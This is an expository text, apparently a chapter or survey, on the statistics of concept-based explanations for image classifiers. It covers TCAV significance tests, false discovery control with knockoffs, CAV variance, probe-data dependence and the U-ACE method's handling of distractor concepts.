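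$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random concepts with a score at least as extreme}}{1+m}$$

With 99 random concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

This differs from the t-test of Kim and colleagues, which compares a concept's average TCAV score with 0.5. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.51 is significant at the 5% level. The t-test shows that a score is repeatable, but not that it is large or that the model uses the concept. In the striped-triangle experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, "red" would pass any test of this kind, because its high score came from a stable overlap with "triangle".

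The comparison with random photographs may also be too easy to pass. Pictures of keyboards share desks and indoor lighting, which random pictures don't, so a keyboard CAV is more likely than a random one to overlap with a direction that the model uses. In a generated dataset, the experimenter can get a better null distribution by drawing many invented shapes that play no role in the label and scoring them.

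A test also needs a definition of "no effect". *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) distinguishes three null hypotheses. Under the global one, the model's output is statistically independent of the concept. Under the global conditional one, it is independent once the other concepts are known. The local conditional one applies the same condition to a single input. For the dog classifier that relies on snow, "mountain" violates the global hypothesis because mountains and snow appear together. It satisfies the global conditional one only if snow is among the other concepts. The same paper proves that independence between two concepts is not equivalent to a right angle between their vectors, so measuring the angle between two CAVs cannot replace a test of independence.

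### Fifty tests at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags an unused concept 5% of the time. With 50 distractors, we should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

Two distractors flagged as significant are therefore not evidence of a fault in the method. If all 2,020 words in Piratla and colleagues' largest list were irrelevant, about 101 would be flagged by chance. Correlated distractors have the same expected number of false alarms, but the false alarms tend to occur together, so more runs have none and more have many.

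The strict remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 concepts, a threshold of 0.05/50 = 0.001 for each keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. This requires at least 999 random concepts in the null distribution, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.001. The stricter threshold also makes weakly relevant concepts hard to detect.

A milder approach is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected concepts that are unused. If a method selects all 12 relevant concepts and two distractors, the share is 2/14, or 14%. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) borrows this idea from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease, and applies it to directions in a network's representation. Running a separate randomization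 test for each direction requires many samples, because each test needs fresh ones for the guarantee to hold. The paper describes an alternative in which the analyst uses a shared reference distribution to estimate how likely each direction is to be a false discovery.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, control the FDR with artificial copies of the concepts. A knockoff of "snow" is a column of made-up activations that correlates with the other concepts just as the real activations do, but whose construction ignores the label. A linear model with a penalty on absolute weights then receives all $p$ real concepts and their $p$ copies. Each concept's statistic is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

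$$W_j=|\hat b_j|-|\hat b_{j+p}|$$

For an unused concept, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many unused concepts have strongly positive values by luck. Let $n_+(t)$ be the number of concepts whose statistic is at least $t$, and $n_-(t)$ the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. For a target rate $q$, the method looks for the smallest positive threshold $t$ with

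$$\frac{1+n_-(t)}{n_+(t)}\le q$$

and selects the $n_+(t)$ concepts that reach it.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the fraction can meet the target at $q=0.05$ only if at least 20 concepts pass. A model with 12 relevant concepts would then usually get an empty explanation, since eight distractors would also have to pass. At $q=0.1$, the minimum is ten concepts.

Even with the knockoffs, Xu and colleagues found that standard ways of learning concepts led to selecting more than 80% of all concepts. They explain that a trained feature extractor makes nearly every concept depend slightly on the label, and the guarantee excludes only concepts whose true weight is exactly zero. They therefore added a training penalty that pushes more weights to zero. This shortens the explanation by changing the learned concepts, so it isn't an option for someone who has to explain an existing model with a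 fixed list.

Their guarantee also concerns the best linear prediction of the class label from the listed concepts. In the holiday photographs, "mountain" has a true weight of 0.6 in that prediction once "snow" is missing from the list. Selecting "mountain" would be a correct discovery by this definition even though the model doesn't use mountains, so FDR control protects against chance findings but doesn't rule out proxies like this one.

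### Noise from the choice of random photographs

Each new batch of random photographs gives a slightly different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) show that, under mild assumptions, if the concept photographs stay the same and the number $N$ of random photographs grows, the CAV approaches a limit and its variance falls in proportion to $1/N$. The same holds for the sensitivity of a single image, because this is the inner product of the CAV with a gradient.

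The experiments covered images, text, tables of personal data and image-text models. For each $N$ between 10 and 300, 50 CAVs were learned from different random samples, and the whole procedure was repeated ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as predicted in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed about the same in most of them.

TCAV scores are noisy because TCAV counts only the sign of each image's sensitivity. If an image's true sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip its contribution from 0 to 1. Such images share the same CAV, so many can flip together, and averaging over the class doesn't remove the noise.

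*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple model. For one image, the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. It is positive with probability $P=\Phi(\sqrt N\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The image's 0-or-1 contribution then has variance $P(1-P)$. For a weak positive concept with $\mu/\sigma=0.1$, this variance falls from 0.21 at $N=25$ to 0.13 at $N=100$ and 0.02 at $N=400$. For a neutral concept, $\mu=0$, so $P=0.5$ and the variance is 0.25 for every $N$.

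This is a problem for tests with distractors, because a distractor should be a neutral concept. A single TCAV run can give a neutral concept a score near 0 or 1 even if the CAV is very precise.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photographs into $s$ batches, learning a CAV from each and averaging the TCAV scores, as the original procedure does. The variance of the average is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each CAV noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. In their model, the weak concept above has an expected score of 0.98 with one batch of 400 photographs, 0.84 with four batches of 100 and 0.69 with 16 batches of 25. Splitting the photographs therefore makes the distractors' scores more stable but also brings the relevant concepts' scores closer to them.

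Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all photographs for one CAV and replaces the hard count with a smooth one. An image with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, so a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. A very large $\alpha$ gives ordinary TCAV again. They propose two settings:

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}\qquad\qquad \alpha^{\dagger}=\frac{\sqrt N}{\sigma}$$

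The first matches the expected score of the average over $s$ batches. The second turns each contribution into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. For a neutral concept and one image, their formulas give these variances:

| Method | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Average over five batches | 0.050 | 0.22 |
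| α-TCAV with $\alpha^{*}$ for five batches | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^{\dagger}$ | 0.083 | 0.29 |

None of these values shrinks as $N$ grows, because both settings make the count sharper at the same rate as the CAV becomes more precise. With $\alpha^{\dagger}$, a neutral concept's contribution is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is correct for a probability of this kind, but ranking concepts by it will still put distractors near the top by chance.

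Schnoor and colleagues also compared the methods on bird photographs, with three networks, ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the CAV per setting. The smooth version with $\alpha^{*}$ had the lowest variance, but the order of the concepts barely changed. The choice of reference examples mattered more. Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference direction from all birds with and without an attribute, and another from comparisons within each species, so that differences between species would not distort it. The number of images in a class that counted as positively sensitive could differ considerably between the two. Neither smoothing nor more photographs can correct a CAV that points partly towards the wrong concept.

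### Different probe data, different explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the photographs used to explain it. The model was the scene classifier discussed earlier, which distinguishes 365 kinds of places. The probe datasets were ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both with labels for objects and their parts. They ran three explanation methods on each. With the linear surrogate, the concepts with the largest weights included:

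| Scene | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

They also used NetDissect, a method that labels individual neurons with the concept that best matches their activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

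The TCAV test used 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined, with a CAV learned for each concept from each dataset. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between a concept's two CAVs averaged about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

The model was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. The photographs may not explain all of them either. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the probe dataset determines which concepts are available, so replacing ADE20K with Pascal can change the concept set too. The CAV comparison avoids this by using the same 32 concept names, but some of the disagreement could be sampling noise. The cosine between two CAVs for the same concept, trained on separate halves of ADE20K, would be a useful baseline. If it were 0.9,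 the drop to 0.08 would be due to the change of dataset. If it were 0.2, most of the disagreement would already be present within one dataset.

Rare concepts are a likely source of trouble. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20K images (about 100), and only 60% of these were used for the fit. Piratla and colleagues designed their estimator partly to report the uncertainty that rare concepts cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the model's training data, but acknowledge that few suitable datasets exist. They tested each method in only one setting, so the size of the effect could differ for other models.

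Their finding that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain also affects how we should score explanations. The gap was even wider for the CUB bird photographs than for scenes, with a median precision score of 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. They then took ten random scene classes and used a method that splits a prediction into concept vectors to find the five most important concepts for each. In every class, at least one of the five was harder to learn than the class itself, and for "bathroom" and "kitchen" all five were.

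Noise in the concept activations shrinks a surrogate's weights. If the noise in a single concept's activation has the same variance as the signal, the expected weight is half what it would be without noise. A relevant concept can therefore rank below a distractor because its detector is poor, even if the model relies on that concept. To separate this from a failure of the attribution method, the experimenter can choose distractors that are as common and as easy to learn as the relevant concepts.

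### Checking the scores that grade explanations

The formula that grades an explanation can also be at fault. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores used to judge descriptions of neurons, such as "this neuron responds to zebras". Each score compares the neuron's activity with labels that mark which inputs contain the concept. They damaged the labels on purpose and checked whether the scores fell. In the missing labels test, they removed each positive label with a probability of one half. In the extra labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels had roughly doubled.

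Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 10 images with zebras in a collection of 10,000. The damaged labels then mark either five of those images or all 10 plus 10 others:

| Score | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of labelled images that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
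| Accuracy: share of images where label and neuron agree | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| F1: a combined measure of precision and recall | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU: images with both, divided by images with either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extra labels don't change recall, and the missing ones don't change precision. Neither changes accuracy much, because nearly all images contain no zebra and leave the neuron inactive.

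Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on vision and language models in eight settings, and also on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Recall fell for none of the real neurons when they added labels. Accuracy fell for 24% when they removed labels and for 70% when they added them. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector separates two groups, fell for only 59% when they added labels. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when they computed it on a sample where half the inputs were among the most activating, a common way to save effort.

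Most failures came from rare concepts, which may explain why the CAVs of Ramaswamy and colleagues look accurate by AUC while many concepts look hard to learn by precision. The average AUC for the 32 shared concepts was 92% on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal, while the median precision score for the full list was 7.6%. These results differ in both the concepts covered and the measure used. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a detector that finds 90% of those images and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has a high AUC, but only about 8% of the images it flags contain the concept.

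Oikarinen and colleagues regard their tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons with known concepts, where 1 is the best possible result. Correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. Precision had failed the missing labels test but scored 0.80, almost the same as F1 (0.81). A score that fails one of the tests can therefore still be useful for choosing between descriptions that are clearly right and clearly wrong.

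Robustness measures can respond differently to the same error in the answer key. Suppose a ranking is perfect, but half of the 12 relevant concepts are deleted from the key. Top-12 recall stays at 100% because the remaining six are still among the top 12. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from zero to about 5% because the six deleted concepts still rank high but now count as distractors. Every measure is worth checking this way before it is used to compare methods.

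### Changing one thing at a time

Scores can change because of the concept set, the probe data, the random examples or the network itself. An experiment can separate these causes if it varies each one while keeping the others fixed. A reasonable design would have these parts:

- six networks, trained with different seeds on generated images;
- two concept sets, the 12 relevant concepts alone and the same 12 with 50 distractors;
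- two probe datasets with the same concept labels but different correlations between concepts;
- ten redraws of the random examples and of the images within each probe dataset.

This gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 240 explanations per method. The experimenter first measures the causal effect of every concept in each network, then compares each explanation with the effects measured in the network it explains.

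The redraws show how much noise to expect. Suppose two explanations of the same network, with the same concept set and probe dataset, have an average Kendall's tau of 0.85 over the 12 relevant concepts. If adding the distractors gives a tau of 0.83, they have hardly changed the explanation. If changing the probe dataset gives a tau of 0.4, the explanation depends heavily on the probe data. The distractors might also do harm in only one of the two probe datasets, for example where they are correlated with relevant concepts. An experiment that changed the concept set and the probe dataset together could not detect this.

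The 50 distractors should vary between redraws, because one fixed set could be unusually harmless. The redraws with and without distractors should use the same images to keep the comparison fair.

The 240 explanations are not independent, because redraws for the same network share its peculiarities. Claims about networks in general therefore depend on how many networks are tested. If distractors had no systematic effect, each network would be equally likely to do better or worse with them. The chance that all would change in the same direction would then be 2/32, or 6.3%, with five networks and 2/64, or 3.1%, with six. Six is therefore the smallest number of networks for which complete agreement is significant at the 5% level, however many times the experimenter redraws the photographs.

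## What happens when irrelevant concepts are added to the list?

Piratla and colleagues tested how irrelevant concepts affect a surrogate's weights. They took a list of 12 concepts for a classifier of cars and planes, added as many as 50 animal names, and checked whether the original concepts kept their ranking. They argue that ordinary regression becomes less reliable as the list grows. To address this, they propose U-ACE (uncertainty-aware concept explanations), which shrinks the weights of concepts whose activations are uncertain. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and revised it in 2024.

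### Why a longer list can bury the relevant concept

Suppose a model uses a single concept and the list has $K$ concepts, so $K-1$ of them are distractors. The regression gives the relevant concept its correct weight of 1. Each distractor should get zero, but its estimated weight is a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. One distractor stays below the relevant concept with probability $\Phi(1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. If the errors are independent, the relevant concept stays first with probability

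$$P=\Phi(1/s)^{K-1}$$

For $s=0.5$, a single distractor has only a 2.3% chance of ranking above the relevant concept. The chance that the relevant concept stays first is 79% with 10 distractors, 32% with 50, and 10% with 100.

The result depends heavily on $s$. If $s$ is 0.25, the relevant concept stays first with probability 0.997 even among 100 distractors. The source of the error therefore matters. Using four times as many photographs halves the error due to a small probe dataset, but it doesn't reduce error in the concept vectors, which comes from the example pictures or the CLIP scores that define each concept. The argument depends on this second kind of error. It also assumes signed scores, so that a distractor with a weight of −3 doesn't displace the relevant concept. If the analyst ranks by absolute value, large negative errors count too, and the three probabilities fall to 0.63,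 0.10 and 0.01.

Whether least squares produces such errors is a separate question. Let $h$ be the model's representation of a photograph, with $D$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and let the output be $w\cdot h$ for a vector $w$ of length 1. The estimated vector of concept $k$ is $w_k=u_k+e_k$, where $u_k$ is the correct direction, also of length 1, and $e_k$ is an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. If the concept vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, the regression can fit each concept almost separately, and the weight is

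$$\hat w_k=\frac{w_k\cdot w}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}$$

The correct direction of a distractor is perpendicular to $w$, so the numerator contains only the error $e_k\cdot w$, which has standard deviation $\sigma$. Piratla and colleagues ignore the vector's error in the denominator, so the denominator is 1. This gives $s=\sigma$ and the formula above.

This derivation has two gaps. First, it sets the relevant concept's vector to exactly $w$ and leaves out the overlap between that vector and the distractors, but it keeps the overlap between the distractors and $w$, which is the same quantity. A joint least-squares fit would include both. Because the relevant concept alone reproduces the output perfectly, the fit would give it a weight of 1 and every distractor a weight of exactly 0, as long as there are fewer concepts than dimensions. Second, the denominator leaves out the length that errors in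 $D$ coordinates add to the vector, which make $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ about $1+D\sigma^2$. With $D=512$ and $\sigma=0.5$ this is 129, and the distractors' weights have a standard deviation of 0.004, too small for them to outrank a relevant concept with a weight of 1.

The conclusion largely survives if the relevant concept also has an error, which is more realistic anyway. Its own weight then shrinks to about 1/129, the distractors' weights are still about half that size, and the dimension cancels out of the comparison. With equally large errors in all vectors and many fewer concepts than dimensions, the relevant concept now has a random error of its own, and numerical integration gives the last column here:

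| Concepts on the list | Relevant concept exact, signed ranking | Relevant concept exact, ranking by size | All concepts equally noisy, signed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 51 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The decline in the last column is slower because the relevant concept's error sometimes raises its weight above any distractor's, but long lists still do harm. The same failure can also occur when the list has more concepts than the representation has dimensions, when the model's output isn't linear in the representation, or when an analyst fits the concepts one at a time.

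### How U-ACE discounts uncertain concepts

U-ACE starts from two angles. The first, $\theta_k$, is the angle between CLIP's vector for a photograph $x$ and its vector for a concept word such as "wheel". To find the second, $\alpha_k$, U-ACE matches a direction in the explained model to CLIP's activations over the probe dataset, as O-CBM does, and measures the remaining mismatch between the two sets of activations. This angle is small if the explained model represents wheels much as CLIP does, and close to 90° if no direction in the model matches.

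If the model's version of the concept can lie up to $\alpha_k$ away from CLIP's, the angle between photograph and concept lies somewhere between $\theta_k-\alpha_k$ and $\theta_k+\alpha_k$. The cosine of that angle is the activation, so the activation lies in the interval

$$\cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k\ \pm\ \sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k$$

For a photograph with $\theta_k=60°$, the activation is 0.49 ± 0.15 if the mismatch $\alpha_k$ is 10°. If $\alpha_k$ is 80°, the activation is 0.09 ± 0.85, an interval so wide that it gives almost no information about the photograph. Since $\alpha_k$ summarises the whole probe dataset, the interval may be too narrow for some photographs and too wide for others.

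The next step turns these intervals into a prior, a distribution that expresses what the weights probably look like before the regression sees the model's outputs. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the average half-width of the intervals for concept $k$. The prior is

$$w_k\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon_k^2}\right)$$

An activation error of size $\varepsilon_k$ changes the surrogate's output by $w_k\varepsilon_k$. Under this prior, that product has the same typical size, $\sqrt\lambda$, for every concept. A concept with uncertain activations therefore gets a large weight only if the data strongly support it. In the example, the first concept's prior is 5.7 times as wide as the second's.

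The last step combines the prior with the data. Let $A$ be the table of interval midpoints, with a row per photograph and a column per concept, let $y$ be the model's outputs and let $\beta$ be the inverse of the noise variance. The posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data, is normal with

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\beta A^{\top}A+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\varepsilon_1^2,\dots,\varepsilon_K^2)\qquad\qquad \mu=\beta\,\Sigma A^{\top}y$$

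The entries of $\mu$ are the importance scores, and $\Sigma$ describes their remaining uncertainty. The formula for $\mu$ is the same as in ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, except that each concept has its own penalty.

If the columns of $A$ are nearly uncorrelated, the effect of the penalty is easy to follow. Let $A_k$ be the sum of the squared activations of concept $k$. Then U-ACE multiplies the least-squares weight by

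$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_k^2/(\lambda\beta A_k)}$$

Suppose a relevant concept has a weight of 1 and an average half-width of 0.15, a distractor has a weight of 1.2 and a half-width of 0.85, and $\lambda\beta A_k$ is 0.2 for both. The relevant concept's weight becomes 0.90 and the distractor's becomes 0.26, so the relevant concept now correctly ranks above the distractor.

The correction works here because the distractor is more uncertain than the relevant concept. If both had a half-width of 0.85, both weights would shrink by the same factor and the distractor would keep the larger weight. U-ACE therefore relies on models representing the concepts they use more clearly than the concepts they don't. This is plausible for animal names when a network was trained on cars and planes, since representing a giraffe would do little to help it classify them. It is less plausible for a large network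 trained on many classes, which will represent many things that play no part in any one decision. Nicolson and colleagues' distinction between representing and using a concept applies here. The penalty can also shrink the weight of a relevant concept if CLIP represents it differently from the explained model, because the mismatch is then treated as uncertainty.

### Animals, fruits and a list of 2,020 words

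For the test with animals, Piratla and colleagues used STL-10 photographs of cars and planes and added a tag, the letter U or Z, much as Kim and colleagues had added captions. They started with a list of 12 concepts for the objects and tags, then added increasing numbers of animal names and measured the average rank of the original 12. In a second test, a small network classified images by colour, and the distractors were names of fruits. U-ACE suppressed the distractors better than the competing regressions in both tests. The paper shows these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction is clear but small differences between methods are hard to judge.

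Some of the distractors are questionable. "Orange" is a colour as well as a fruit, and CLIP is likely to give a green image a high score for "lime". If the classifier depends on green, the score for "lime" will closely track its output. A high weight for "lime" could then be noise, or the method could have found green under another name. "Jaguar" is also a make of car, and CLIP will have been trained on many captions of car photographs that use the word. If "jaguar" came first and everything else were perfect, the average rank would rise only from 6.5 to 7.5, but a measure based on the highest-scoring distractor would show a complete failure.

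It is also uncertain whether the classifier uses all 12 original concepts. A classifier can separate cars from planes with very few features, perhaps wings and wheels. If it ignores some of the 12, a method that ranks those below an animal concept loses points without having made an error. Changing one concept at a time and recording the output, as Goyal and colleagues did, would show which of the 12 are relevant.

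The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes, and the list of 2,020 words from annotators' notes. Forty classes had a known spurious feature, something that tends to appear with the object without being part of it. U-ACE ranked this feature among the ten most important concepts in 25 of the 40 classes, and two baselines did so in 22 and 14. A random ranking would do so in about 0.2 of the 40 classes on average, so all three methods did far better than chance even with such a long list.

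U-ACE's small lead over the better baseline is weak evidence that it is the better method. Even if U-ACE found the feature in all 22 of that baseline's classes and in three more, all three differences would favor the same method a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. Its lead over the other baseline, which found the feature in 14 classes, is stronger evidence. If U-ACE found the feature in all 14 of those classes and in 11 more, the corresponding probability would be 0.1%, though it would be higher if each method succeeded in classes where the other failed.

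The top-ten measure also ignores what fills the other nine places, so an explanation that lists the spurious feature tenth, after nine distractors, counts as a success. Results from Aysel and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. When they ranked the concepts for each image by the product of weight and activation, the top-ranked concept was present in only about 55% of correctly classified images and 49% of all test images. The score was lower still for the top three or top five concepts. Some of these absent concepts may not be distractors, since a model can also use a concept's absence as evidence.

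### How much of the gain comes from shrinkage alone?

Any penalty on the weights will suppress some noise, so a fair comparison has to give the baselines a good penalty too. In their work on scene classifiers, Piratla and colleagues compared explanations using a distance, where lower is better. A baseline with tuned regularisation scored 0.12 and 0.11 in two comparisons, while U-ACE scored 0.09 and 0.11, so U-ACE kept little of its advantage in explanation quality. Two sets of results in the paper also differ for the same default settings, which is another reason not to treat a gap of 0.03 as meaningful.

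A second comparison measured how much an explanation changes when the analyst switches to another probe dataset, a problem Ramaswamy and colleagues had described. The tuned baseline drifted by 0.46 and U-ACE by 0.19. Evidently, a uniform penalty can be tuned to give good explanations on one collection of photographs and still leave them dependent on that collection. A plausible reason is that it treats all concepts alike. When the model hardly represents a concept, that concept's activations consist mostly of incidental features, such as lighting, which differ between collections. U-ACE penalises these concepts more. However, stability doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because a method that shrinks the same relevant concept towards zero on both datasets is also stable.

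U-ACE doesn't always give the best results, and on the CUB bird photographs it did worse than TCAV with labelled concepts. CUB's annotated concepts are details such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a bill. U-ACE relies on CLIP to match the concept words to images instead of using these labels, so it inherits CLIP's mistakes about fine details. Where good labels exist, the better concept activations they provide may matter more than U-ACE's better regression.

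### Rivals that test or erase concepts

U-ACE returns a weight for every concept, and the reader must decide which weights are large enough to matter. Other methods are meant to select the important concepts automatically. Xu and colleagues tested one about half a year before U-ACE appeared, using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no annotations such as smiling or having a beard. They explained an invented label rather than a real one. To create it, they picked some of the learned concepts at random, gave them positive or negative weights of equal size, and set all other weights to zero, which made the remaining concepts distractors by construction. They then added noise and used the sign of the total to determine the label.

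A standard logistic regression with a penalty on absolute weights counted every concept with a non-zero weight as important. Its false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target in most settings, and it made many false discoveries when the penalty was weak. The knockoff method stayed below the target over ten trials per setting, and it found more of the relevant concepts as their weights grew. These distractors make a harder test than the animal names because faces do have beards and smiles, and such attributes are correlated with each other. However, the test is easier in that the label follows a linear rule, as the method assumes, and there is no separate network to explain.

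In the same paper, Xu and colleagues coloured handwritten digits in six colours and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and redraws it from them. They then intervened by changing one number at a time and counting how often a digit classifier gave a different answer for the redrawn image. They picked out numbers that controlled shape, width, colour and brightness, and regarded colour and brightness as unimportant for recognising a digit. With an ordinary autoencoder, the knockoff method selected all four. With the extra training penalty that the paper recommends, it selected only shape and width. The false discoveries with the ordinary autoencoder don't contradict the statistical guarantee, which concerns concepts with exactly zero effect, but a user would still have concluded that colour matters.

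*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* replaces the regression with a separate test for each concept, run as a series of bets. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, image by image, that the model's output depends on the concept. If it doesn't, the bets are fair and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is sufficient evidence of dependence at the 5% level. With $m$ concepts on the list and a false discovery rate of $q$, the first concept's wealth has to reach $m/q$, the second's $m/(2q)$, and so on.

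With 12 concepts and $q=0.05$, the first concept to pass the test needs a wealth of 240. Adding 50 distractors raises this to 1,240. If the wealth grows by 10% per image, reaching it takes 75 images instead of 58. The number of images needed grows only slowly as distractors are added, and the guarantee holds for a list of any length. But if a concept has to add information beyond all others on the list, "snow" and a near-perfect duplicate can both fail even though the model depends on snow, because neither adds anything to the other.

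The test data in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* contain more than one kind of distractor. Each image is a grid of coloured handwritten digits. A network counts the digits of each colour and value, and the explanation concerns its predicted number of red threes. Blue twos and purple sevens appear independently of the red threes. The number of red threes depends on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, and the number of green fives depends on the number of blue zeros. Blue zeros are therefore correlated with red threes, but they add no information once the number of green fives is known.

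Over 100 repetitions, the test for simple dependence kept false alarms for blue twos and purple sevens within the 5% limit and ranked these two last at every sample size from 100 to 1,600. The test for added information also kept false alarms for blue zeros within the limit when it used a flexible measure of similarity. With a linear measure, it rarely detected anything, even the true dependencies. With only 100 images, even the flexible version ranked blue twos above green fives.

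These results show statistical dependence, which doesn't establish that the network uses a concept. The network counts digits with an accuracy above 99%, presumably by looking at the digits themselves. Adding a green five to an image without changing the red threes should therefore leave the count of red threes the same. Green fives are a proxy, so ranking them highly would be a mistake in an explanation of what the network uses.

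In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from a model's representation to find two kinds of smallest set. The first contains just enough concepts to preserve the prediction when all others are erased, and the second contains just enough that erasing them changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, for instance, "harbour" alone is enough to preserve the prediction.

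If erasing a concept never changes the prediction, whatever else is missing, that concept can't belong to either kind of set, because the set would work without it and so wouldn't be the smallest. In principle, this excludes distractors without a threshold or regression. A list of 62 concepts has about $4.6\times10^{18}$ subsets, too many to try, so the method assumes that once a prediction matches the original, restoring another erased concept won't change it. The larger difficulty, which Canizales and colleagues acknowledge, is that erasing one concept can alter others. If "lime" and "green" have similar vectors, erasing "lime" also removes some green, so the distractor appears to matter. One of their explanations for pictures of deer combines "rack" with the negative of "industrial". It is unclear whether the classifier responds to an absence of industry or "industrial" merely overlaps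 with something else.

*BaTCAVe* (2024), a method for explaining the behaviour of robots, keeps TCAV's approach but replaces the single concept vector with a distribution of vectors. It advises users to reject a score if the vectors classify held-out examples poorly. If accuracy is good, it advises them to trust a score that varies little between vectors and to treat one that varies more as imprecise. This advice helps against noise, but it would still lead users to trust the score of a distractor with clear, consistent examples, such as the "red" triangles of Nicolson and colleagues.

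### Choosing the distractors

These experiments add different kinds of irrelevant concepts, and a method can pass with one kind and fail with another. A good test includes at least three kinds and reports the results for each separately.

**Unrelated concepts** have no connection to the task or to the relevant concepts. Adding them shows how much importance a method assigns to noise. What they test depends on whether they occur in the probe data. The photographs of cars and planes contain no giraffes, so the activation for "giraffe" varies only with incidental features of those photographs. In the counting task, every image contains one or two blue twos, and the network has to recognise them to count them. This second case also tests U-ACE's assumption that models represent unused concepts poorly, because the network represents an irrelevant concept very well.

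**Related but unused concepts** are of the same kind as the relevant ones. For a network that recognises U and Z tags, they could be other letters that never appear as tags, and for a colour classifier, colours missing from its training data. Their vectors will often lie close to those of relevant concepts, so they test whether a method can distinguish similar vectors. They are also the easiest to choose wrongly, as "orange" and "lime" illustrate. An experimenter should confirm by intervention that the model does not use the concept, and check that the word has no second meaning that connects it to the task.

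**Correlated concepts** are the hardest kind, because more data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model's output equals a relevant concept with variance 1, but the analyst measures that concept with noise of variance $\tau^2$. A distractor, also with variance 1, has a correlation of $\rho$ with the relevant concept, and the analyst measures it without noise. With unlimited data, least squares gives the weights

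$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{distractor}}=\frac{\tau^2\rho}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}$$

Without noise, these are 1 and 0 for any correlation below 1. If the noise is as large as the signal, they are:

| Correlation | Relevant concept | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The distractor gets a larger weight than the relevant concept above a correlation of about 0.62. A penalty based on uncertainty makes this worse, because here the relevant concept is the uncertain one. If the penalty adds 1 to the relevant concept's variance in the regression, then at a correlation of 0.8 the relevant concept gets a weight of 0.15 and the distractor gets 0.68. U-ACE's experiments with animal names could not have revealed this weakness.

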